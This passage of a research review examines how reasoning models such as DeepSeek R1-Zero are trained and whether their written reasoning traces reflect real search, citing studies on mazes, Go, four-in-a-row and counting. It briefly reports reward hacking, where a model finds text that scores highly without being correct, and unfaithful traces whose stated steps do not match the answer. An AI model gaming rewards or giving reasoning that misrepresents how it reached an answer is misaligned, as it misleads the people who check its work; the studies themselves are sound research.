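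Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 traces each, or about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

The traces grew steadily longer over the run, partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps. Both length and accuracy jumped after that change. The model also reflected more and tried more alternatives, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

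DeepSeek's best-known example is a trace on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, continues, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and returns to the original equation. This has the form of backtracking, but in the published excerpt the model's first step after returning is to square both sides again, so the example provides little evidence about whether it was choosing among alternatives.

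R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in several stages. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give scores for each stage in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature* in September 2025. The last column is IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
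|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1 | Supervised training on thousands of reasoning examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3 | Supervised training on reasoning and other text | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The examples made the model much better at following instructions, but after the full pipeline it was only slightly better than R1-Zero at AIME. They also helped with mathematics, since the score after the first stage was already far above the base model's 15.6%. DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1's output, with strong results. Imitating long reasoning can therefore work well, but the reasoning has to come from somewhere, and R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning could produce it.

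### The methods that DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek had also tried the more explicit forms of search that outsiders suspected OpenAI of using. One was the process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. Learned reward models of any kind were also vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that scores highly without being correct. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain the reward model as reasons for using fixed rules to reward reasoning.

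The other was Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into parts, searched over those parts with the help of a value model, and trained on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so the team limited the number of branches at each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the quality of the value model, which was difficult to train. DeepSeek reported that tree search could still improve answers when paired with a value model trained beforehand, but it failed as a way for the model to keep improving itself.

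One team's failure doesn't show that the method can't work, but it fits the poor results Xiang and colleagues had when they tried to build training data this way.

R1-Zero's results contradict Xiang and colleagues' claims that pure reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce this kind of reasoning in the language models of the time, and that a first stage of training on written searches was critical. Their account of what the reasoning is could still be right, since a model could learn to search with or without that first stage. The results also support their expectation that reinforcement learning would contribute most of the performance. They don't show how OpenAI trained o1.

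Other groups soon repeated the basic procedure. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a February 2025 project that applied reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards to a base model and released its code, data and weights.

### What the base model already knew

"Pure" reinforcement learning is a slightly misleading name, because R1-Zero began with everything that DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from its training text. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes sometimes, though this can be quite rare. If one trace in a thousand contained a useful return to an earlier step, R1-Zero's training would have produced about 5,300 such traces even if the behavior had never become more common. Xiang and colleagues measured a backtracking rate of under 0.5% with ordinary prompts, in models already trained to give tidy answers. Reinforcement learning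 may be able to start from a rate that low, even though it is close to zero.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "aha"-style self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. They also found that the usual form of GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer among its tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token of a short one. Training can therefore lengthen wrong answers without improving the model's reasoning, so growth in trace length is poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

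Guo and colleagues partly agree. They conclude that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation unlock it. They still describe reflection as something that emerged during training. Both can be true if the model already reflected occasionally and training made this common and taught the model when to do it, but then "emerged" is too strong a word for reflection itself.

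In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested how the starting model affects the results of reinforcement learning. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the puzzle from the Stream of Search experiments. Qwen improved far more. Before training, it had already shown more of certain behaviours, particularly verification and backtracking. The other behaviours studied were subgoal setting (aiming for a useful intermediate result) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). A player trying to make 24 does both by noticing that 24 is 6 × 4 and then looking for ways to make a 6 and a 4.

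The difference between Llama and Qwen could have many causes, so the researchers also changed how Llama was trained before reinforcement learning. When they first trained it on examples that contained these behaviours, it matched or exceeded Qwen's improvement under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct answers. Further pre-training on mathematical text filtered to contain more of the behaviours also brought Llama level with Qwen. These experiments are much better evidence than counting the word "wait", although both models were small and Countdown is a favourable case, because a player can hardly do well at it without trying and rejecting combinations.

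They also support part of the case for search data. A model that seldom verifies or backtracks benefits from seeing examples first, as Xiang and colleagues expected, but the examples don't need to be logs of a search algorithm or even lead to the right answer. A model that already verifies and backtracks has learned to do so from ordinary pre-training text.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examines what each training stage contributes, using synthetic problems so that the experimenters could control the training data at each stage. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities when pre-training had covered the basic operations but left room for improvement, and when the new problems were hard but not out of reach. With the same total computation, combining reinforcement learning with mid-training (further training on selected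 text between pre-training and reinforcement learning) worked better than using all the computation for reinforcement learning.

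## What do reasoning traces look like when drawn as search trees?

Reinforcement learning can make a model write "wait" and go back more often, but counting such words doesn't show whether a whole trace has the structure of a search. Determining that requires drawing the trace as a tree. Drawing long traces by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model draw the trees and then check a sample of its output.

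### How free text becomes a tree

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each reasoning trace in two layers. The tree layer holds the partial solutions and links each to the one it builds on. The jump layer lists the order in which the trace visits them and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the tree from the problem and the trace, and then generated the labelled jumps.

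The earlier make-24 trace has five moves in this scheme. It calculates 4 + 9, backtracks to the start, then calculates 10 − 4, 13 − 9 and 6 × 4. That makes two attempts at a solution, one ending at 10, 13, 13 and the other at 24.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of distinct end points in the tree | 2 |
| Jump distance | Average number of links between the end points of successive attempts | 4 (one up, three down) |
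| Success rate | Share of attempts that are correct | 1/2 |
| Verification rate | Share of moves that check earlier work | 0 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one | 0 |

To test whether the extractor could recover known trees, Zeng and colleagues built 82 trees, had Gemini turn them into prose and corrected the result by hand. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the extractor scored 0.943 for the trees and 0.940 for the jumps. The scores depended heavily on the labelling model, falling to 0.867 and 0.672 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was also easier than the real task, because no tree had more than 20 nodes and Gemini had drafted the prose it was reading. On real traces from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, human checkers accepted about 80% of the extractions.

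In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to puzzles from the board game Go. Each node is a move analysed in the trace, and each branch ends in a verdict of win, lose or unresolved. Two Go experts checked 300 extractions. They accepted the list of first moves considered in 98% of them, the assignment of later moves to branches in 95%, and the verdicts in 93%.

The labelling rules also affect the shape of the tree. For mathematics, the instructions in *ReJump* add a new branch only when the trace switches methods, and they mark the old method as abandoned. A model that worked on two methods side by side would therefore appear to abandon each in turn. Other schemes count branches differently, so tree widths from different studies are barely comparable.

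Missing text is a bigger problem, because no extraction method can recover a step that the text leaves out. Google shows users only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, and a summary can compress several branches into a sentence. A tree drawn from the summary may therefore be much smaller than the search the model wrote.

### Different tasks produce different trees

Zeng and colleagues drew trees for five reasoning models on MATH-500 and make-24. All five tried far more solutions on make-24, and their successive attempts were farther apart. This makes sense because most competition problems have only one or two workable approaches, while make-24 has many first steps that look equally plausible.

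Models with similar accuracy could have quite different trees. DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions than xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta and moved farther between them, but a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to explore least, though this result is unreliable because the experiment limited the model to 1,048 tokens. With a limit of 10,000, it solved every make-24 puzzle.

Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on make-24, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B, but their individual attempts were no more likely to be right. They did better because they made more, and more varied, attempts before answering. That fits the idea that training taught them to explore, but not the idea that it mainly taught them to recognise good openings.

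The tree's shape can also help identify correct answers, though the useful shape depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues sampled three answers per puzzle and compared majority voting with choosing a trace by its jump distance. On make-24, choosing the trace with the longest jumps raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 76% to 82%. On small Sudoku grids, choosing the trace with the shortest jumps raised Grok's accuracy from 91% to 96%. A Sudoku solver can usually build on what it has already filled in, so starting over often means something has gone wrong.

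Reinforcement learning increased jump distance in a small model trained on make-24 and decreased it in a larger model trained on MATH-500. The models differ in size, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Searching for the vital move in Go

In a Go life-and-death problem, the player must find a move that saves or kills a group of stones however the opponent replies. A plausible move fails if even one reply refutes it, so looking ahead helps. Bai and colleagues gave nine models 600 of these problems in two versions. One version listed four possible first moves, and the other required the model to find its own.

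The table shows results for five of the models on the easiest problems, without options. Depth is the number of steps from the starting position to the end of the longest branch, including the verdict. The wasted share is the proportion of the tree under wrong first moves.

| Model | First moves considered | Switches between them | Depth | Wasted share | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 82.3% | 27.8% |
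| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 83.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 87.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 95.0% | 2.4% |

Bai and colleagues combine three quantities into a score for search efficiency:

search efficiency = 100 × [0.5 × (1 − W) + 0.3 × F + 0.2 × (1 − R)]

W is the wasted share. F is 1 if the trace explores the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. R measures how late the correct move appears, from 0 for first to 1 for never. In the paper's account, successful models propose the right move early and keep working on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine, got 65% of the easy problems without options right and considered only about 2.1 first moves on them, though its tree comes from a summary.

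The score tracks accuracy closely, partly because of how it is defined. It is higher when a trace gives more attention to the correct move, and a model that spends most of its trace on one move will often choose it. A model that recognised the answer at once and wrote a few lines defending it would score very well with little search.

In the version with four options, a process that gave each option equal space, in random order, would score 32.5 on average. On the medium and hard problems, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 30.1 and 34.3. These models were right only 22% to 34% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. Their traces contain candidates, replies and verdicts, so they pass the test of form, but the models distributed their effort about as well as chance.

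Better search is possible on these problems. KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network to guide its tree search, solved 43% of the hard problems without options, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the easy ones, Gemini solved 65%, KataGo 49% and an unguided Monte Carlo tree search 5%. Some of the language models' failures had little to do with search. Bai and colleagues found traces that misread the board or lost track of captured stones, so even a good search procedure would have been working from the wrong position.

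### What would count as systematic?

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander through the possibilities instead of exploring them systematically. They define a systematic exploration by three conditions:

- It is valid, meaning that every step follows the rules of the problem.
- It is effective, meaning that it reaches at least one solution.
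- It contains only necessary states. Removing any of them would break the chain of steps or lose a solution or a dead end.

This is a demanding standard. It would exclude 43% of the symbolic searches that Gandhi and colleagues used as training data for Countdown, because those searches never reached the target. A process can therefore be a search without being systematic in this sense.

The necessity condition does identify a real weakness, which is that models keep poor track of what they have already tried. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times in one trace. QwQ-32B alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. The solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) = 24. An ordinary search program avoids this repetition by keeping a list of visited states. A language model has all its earlier attempts in the text, but it still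 has to detect when a new attempt repeats one of them.

Lu and colleagues also explain why wandering can be hard to detect. Suppose that finding a solution takes d decisions, that the model keeps the right branch open with probability q at each one, and that there are m solutions. They give the chance of finding at least one as:

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the chance is above 99.9% at a depth of 10 but only 57% at a depth of 50. A benchmark of shallow problems would make such a model look nearly perfect. The formula overstates the benefit of having many solutions because it treats them as independent, when solutions in one tree often share branches. A perfectly organised search with occasional arithmetic mistakes would show the same decline, so falling accuracy alone can't show that a model wanders.

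Their main experiment asked six models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included repeats. All six found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew. The models had to write their attempts in a fixed format, so an ordinary program could check them without a labelling model. But the task required finding every ordering, whereas most searches succeed while skipping nearly all the possibilities. The results are therefore good evidence that these models were bad at exhaustive enumeration, but weaker evidence about how well they searched for a single answer.

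### Giving up too early and carrying on too long

A search can waste effort by leaving a good branch too soon. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues call this underthinking. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. To capture the waste when a model drops a good idea, the researchers also measured how much of each wrong answer had helped the model reach a correct line of thought.

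The difference in switching is large, but it doesn't show that switching causes errors, because hard problems would lead to more of both. Traces that had already found a correct line of reasoning and then left it are more convincing evidence.

Models also keep reasoning after they have reached an answer. Xingyu Chen and colleagues studied this in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025), which Zeng and colleagues cite as earlier evidence of overthinking. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) reports that models like o1 often go through several rounds of solutions on easy mathematics problems. Some researchers measure overthinking by length alone. For example, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts by defining it as using tokens that bring little or no improvement.

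A tree can show more precisely where a trace wastes effort. If a trace finds the answer on its second attempt and then makes two more, half of its four attempts were unnecessary, so its overthinking rate is 50%. Zeng and colleagues found overthinking in all five of their reasoning models, and more of it in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B than in the ordinary models used for comparison. Their measure doesn't count simple checks as overthinking. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 2, 8, 10 and 10, it repeated the calculation to confirm it, which counts as verification.

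Whether a second derivation is wasteful depends on the problem. In make-24, a single calculation shows whether an answer is correct, so a model that keeps searching after finding a correct one has failed to apply the goal test. In a long proof, the model can't confirm that its first answer is right, so deriving it another way is a sensible precaution.

### Which kind of search do the trees resemble?

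In the Go traces, the models mostly finished with one first move before starting on the next, whereas breadth-first search would keep switching between them. DeepSeek-R1 visited an average of 5.6 first moves, which takes at least 4.6 switches, and it made 4.8. Following the same moves breadth-first to a depth of only two would take about ten. Kimi-K2.5 went back to an earlier first move roughly once per trace. The true number of returns is probably higher, because the labelling merges exact repeats.

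That is the order of a depth-first search, but with very short branches. Reference solutions to the hard Go problems average 11.9 moves, yet without options no model's deepest branch averaged more than 5.0 steps. The models also did not look further ahead when the problem required it. DeepSeek-R1's trees had an average depth of 4.5 on easy problems and 4.4 on hard ones. The models ended most lines by judging the position, much as a chess program evaluates a position it has no time to explore. This is a reasonable way to search if the judgments are good, but the results with four options suggest that they were poor.

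The match is looser on make-24. An exhaustive depth-first search changes the last step first, so its successive attempts are close together. Over all 3,888 lines of play, its jump distance would average about 2.4, while a random order would average nearly 6. Zeng and colleagues measured 4.1 for QwQ-32B and 3.4 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The models evidently went back further than a strict depth-first search would, often far enough to change the first step. They also abandoned some lines before the last step, which shortens the jumps, so these averages may understate how often they started over.

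Best-first search is the hardest to recognise, because it always continues from the state that looks most promising, and the tree doesn't record how promising each state looked. When its estimates are bad, it is practically indistinguishable from wandering. If the models were ordering first moves this way in Go, their estimates were bad. Even on easy problems without options, DeepSeek-R1 explored the correct first move first in only 5.3% of traces, and Kimi-K2.5 in 18.4%.

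Newer models may branch less. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning text from four frontier models on 80 competition mathematics problems. A labelling model assigned each passage to a step in an outline of the solution. Width is the largest number of passages at any one step, and depth is the furthest step reached. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the widths in brackets.

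| Model | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 (3–9) | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 (5–19) | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (5–44) | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 (9–49) | 13 | 136 |

All four models' trees reach a similar depth, but Astra's have less than half as many nodes as those of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and about a fifth as many as Sonnet 5's. The brackets show that the models differ most on problems where they branch a lot. On other problems, even Opus 4.8's trees are fairly narrow. Width also includes repeated checks of one step, so a width of 5 doesn't mean five competing approaches.

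These figures suggest that the amount of written exploration varies widely among current models, and that more capable models don't necessarily write more of it. They don't establish a trend across generations, because the older studies used different problems and drew trees differently. Luo and colleagues also caution that they can't tell whether the text reflects the models' internal reasoning. Even if it does, Astra's tree may be narrow because it proposes better steps to begin with, or because it rejects alternatives without writing them down.

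## Does the written search determine the answer?

A model can write out a well-formed search tree and then choose its answer in some other way. The test of use is whether the written alternatives and judgments affect the answer. Chen and colleagues examined this in four-in-a-row, a game played on a board with four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece in any empty cell, and the first to get four in a line wins.

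In the tournament of 27 models, every pair played four games. The developers of 13 models release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces. GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, and on a sample of 140 its trees closely matched a human annotator's.

Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Chen and colleagues treat the second result as causal evidence that search improves play, because the network was the same in both settings. But the high setting also gives the model more computation, whether or not the extra tokens contain a search.

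The number of first moves a model considered (breadth) predicted its win rate, but after controlling for breadth, the number of moves it looked ahead (depth) did not. This is weak evidence that depth is useless, because there were only 14 models and those that searched broadly also tended to search deeply. Average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, counting each player's move separately. Earlier research estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for human players, but it inferred their search trees from the moves they played, so the comparison is rough.

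### Which part of the tree predicts the move?

For deep search to matter, a player has to carry information from the ends of the branches back to the first move. The standard method is minimax backup. Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, with two replies to each. The numbers say how good each position looks for the player who is about to move:

```
move A            5
├── reply a1     −4
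└── reply a2      6
move B            3
├── reply b1      2
└── reply b2      4
```

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, so move A is worth −4 and move B is worth 2. B is therefore better, although A looks better before the opponent replies.

Chen and colleagues compared four formulas for predicting which move a model would play.

| Formula | How it values a first move | A | B |
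|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | Minimax over the whole written tree | −4 | 2 |
| Myopic | The position straight after the move, ignoring replies | 5 | 3 |
| Discount | (1 − γ) × the myopic value + γ × the value backed up from the replies; here γ = 0.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| No-tree | As myopic, but for every legal move, including those the trace never mentions | 5 | 3 |

To value a position, the formulas add up features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked rows of two or three, with weights fitted to each model's play. They then convert the values into probabilities:

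P(move i) = e^V(i) / (e^V(1) + e^V(2) + …)

When A and B are the only options, the myopic formula gives A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree formula gives it about 0.2%. If the model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic formula.

One of the 14 models produced too few usable trees. For each of the other 13, the myopic formula fitted the moves better than the full-tree formula. Where the two disagreed, the myopic formula was right on 1,236 turns and the full-tree formula on 512. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model, which makes the discount formula nearly the same as the myopic one. The no-tree formula did worse than those that used the tree, so the list of candidates in the trace carried information about the choice.

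The result mostly held when Chen and colleagues replaced their features with plain counts of the pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic formula still fitted all 13 models better than the full-tree formula. But γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and for GPT-OSS-120B at both effort levels, so these models may give some weight to deeper positions.

A "myopic" player can still respond to danger, because the formula counts the opponent's open rows. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. A player who sees three in a row and blocks it behaves much like one who has imagined the opponent's next move.

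### Deleting branches from the trace

A formula can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chooses them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and how far ahead it looked. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model as its own reasoning and had it name a move immediately. The table shows how often the move changed for each model.

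| Paragraphs deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Same, but with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. Restoring only the depth-1 paragraphs, which mention the candidate move but simulate no replies to it, brought back nearly all the original choices. Restoring the deeper analysis added almost nothing.

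So the text influences the move, and the deeper lookahead seems to contribute little. But deleting a whole branch removes both the analysis of a move and most mentions of it, and a model may prefer moves that its trace discusses. A paragraph that closes a branch with "so (1,4) is strong" mentions only the first move, so it could count as depth 1 even if the verdict came from looking three moves ahead. Restoring that paragraph would then restore the result of the deeper search. A better test of whether the model compares verdicts would be to rewrite them so that a good move appears to lose.

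Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the myopia. A network's predictions of the board may get less reliable with each move, which would make it sensible to ignore distant positions. The network may also be poor at carrying values back through a tree spread over thousands of tokens, or it may have learned rules of thumb that don't need the tree. They studied only one game, and looking ahead may help more in others.

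### Training on searches of the wrong maze

Another way to test whether a trace's content matters is to train networks on traces with the wrong content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with A* traces in the same notation as Searchformer. For the "swapped" version, they shuffled the traces so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the A* trace from another maze.

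They used two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes with exactly one route between any two cells, while the Searchformer method places walls at random and allows loops. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes for which each network gave a legal path to the goal. The caves are open spaces generated by a random walk, and neither network was trained on them.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Random walls | Caves |
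|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped traces worked at least as well as the correct ones in every column. With random walls they worked far better, and a second training run from different initial weights gave a similar gap. The network trained on swapped traces kept writing searches of mazes other than the one it was given, so the written search wasn't how it found the path.

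Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote a program that replays each trace and checks that every step obeys the rules of A*. They tested networks trained on correct traces on the same kind of maze used in training. When the networks solved a maze, the trace was valid 97.7% of the time for Wilson mazes and 81.1% for mazes with random walls. For Wilson mazes, this share fell to about half when a network trained on shorter searches was given mazes that needed longer ones. In about 7–8% of all responses, the trace was valid but the network gave a different path from the one its search had found.

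Further training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, improved the answers but did not make the traces more reliable. With random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the Wilson network, which began with nearly perfect traces, that share stayed at about 98%.

The experiment shows that accuracy can improve for reasons other than the meaning of the steps. One possible reason is the extra computation that the additional tokens allow. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained on correct traces use them, because those networks can rely on the traces' content, while a network trained on swapped traces has to learn to solve mazes without it. Editing the traces of a network trained on correct ones would test whether it relies on them.

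The results were different when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written in English. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training on solutions alone, 100.0% after correct traces and 98.0% after swapped ones. On mazes with longer corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but here swapped traces gave no advantage over solutions alone, while correct traces helped a lot on the mazes with longer corridors. In the caves, solutions alone did best.

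### When the content starts to matter

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap with synthetic school mathematics problems. Each problem gives relationships between quantities, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh, and the network must work out one of the quantities. A program with a record of which quantities each step depends on can check the trace as well as the answer. The networks had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

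A network trained on swapped traces still solved 81.7% of problems of familiar length, but mainly because many of them were short. On long problems, the irrelevant text did not substitute for working through the calculation. The network solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only about 30% with eleven and 20% with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%. A network trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems and 58.0% of problems with 23 operations, which were longer than any in its training.

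Milder corruption reduced accuracy less. Shuffling 10% of the tokens in the training traces left accuracy almost unchanged, even on problems longer than those in training. However, none of the resulting traces passed the checks. Shuffling 30% lowered accuracy on fifteen-operation problems to 74.9%. A lightly shuffled trace still contains most of the original information, so a strict checker can reject text that the network could still use.

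Training on correct traces didn't guarantee correct reasoning in the output. Among the correct answers to the hardest problems, 31.6% came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces contained correct arithmetic in the proper format but used the wrong quantities, a mistake a reader could easily miss. Puduppully and colleagues say their conclusions are narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter", and that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

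### The argument against calling it thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on both studies. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use the maze results and related work to argue that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as thoughts or reasoning.

A model such as R1-Zero is rewarded for its answer, and the reward doesn't require the preceding text to justify that answer. When researchers can check the text, they often find that its validity doesn't match the correctness of the answer. Phrases such as "aha" and "wait" are poor evidence of insight because models would pick them up from human writing anyway.

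Valmeekam and colleagues also reject the idea that a longer trace means more effort on a harder problem. They gave their maze network 100 empty grids, where any direct route would do. It solved 5 and often filled its limit of 32,000 tokens. On the familiar type of maze, the network's traces tended to be longer when A* searched for longer, but this relationship disappeared on unfamiliar mazes.

They worry that reasoning traces will lead people to trust wrong answers. They cite a study in which people who saw a model's reasoning became more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. They also cite a study in which long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training a smaller model but the hardest for people to understand. They recommend checking the solution instead of judging it by the trace.

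They suggest replacing the language of thinking with "prompt augmentation". On this view, a model adds text to its prompt because the text makes a correct answer more likely, and people don't need to be able to read it. They present this as speculation.

The advice about trust is sound, since a model can give a wrong answer after a convincing trace or reach a right answer despite a faulty one. But prompt augmentation isn't really an alternative to search, because a written search is also text that makes a correct answer more likely. The idea also doesn't explain why only some text helps. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly say that their criticism doesn't apply to research into how the tokens help the model.

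*Position* also claims that a model has no internal state that could change at an "aha" moment, because the next step differs only by one added token. This is less convincing, because activations from earlier tokens remain available to later ones and an added token can change everything that comes after it. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a middle view, in which the tokens store the state of a computation between steps but their ordinary English meaning may not reveal that state. If so, a trace could mislead readers even when it is essential to the answer.

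### Which sentences steer the answer?

Experiments on reasoning models provide better evidence that particular sentences matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

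For every sentence, they had the model finish the problem 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

importance = the sum over all answers a of p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of runs that reach answer a with the sentence in place, and p′(a) is the share without it. A sentence that doesn't change these shares has an importance of zero. If there are only two possible answers, and the correct one appears in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.58.

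Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack, had more influence than those that recall facts or calculate. We would expect this if the text guides a search, because plans and doubts determine what the model tries next. A simpler method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, ranks calculations highest, but it misses the effect of plans the model hasn't yet carried out.

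In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits of four bits each. In its thirteenth sentence it proposed converting the number to decimal, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 bits. The model then pointed out the conflict, rechecked the conversion and found that its first method had counted a leading zero. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to individual sentences, they found links between the decision to recheck, the discovery of the conflict and its resolution.

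This is a good example of the model comparing two approaches and using the result, but it is one example, and the whole study covers only 20 traces. The study also used problems that the model sometimes failed, which made influential sentences easier to find, because no single sentence can make much difference on a problem the model always solves.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering or deleting one step usually had no meaningful effect on whether a trace was enough to reach the correct answer. The two findings are compatible because a sentence can be decisive when the model writes it but redundant once the trace is finished. Deleting a plan from a finished trace leaves the work that followed from it, while Bogdan and colleagues had the model regenerate everything after the changed sentence.

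### Copying an answer from the trace

A model can also depend on its trace without following the reasoning in it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested this in models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using traces that paired correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer line. The models were right 95% and 99% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the answer line was correct, and only 40% and 35% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong.

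This complicates many experiments with edited traces. If the correct answer stays in the text, the model may copy it and appear unaffected by errors in the reasoning. Copying can also make the reasoning seem more important than it is. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on an arithmetic task that it solved 99% of the time without writing any steps. When given complete but wrong traces for ten problems it had answered correctly this way, the model repeated the wrong answer every time. The traces clearly determined the output, but perhaps only because the model copied their results.

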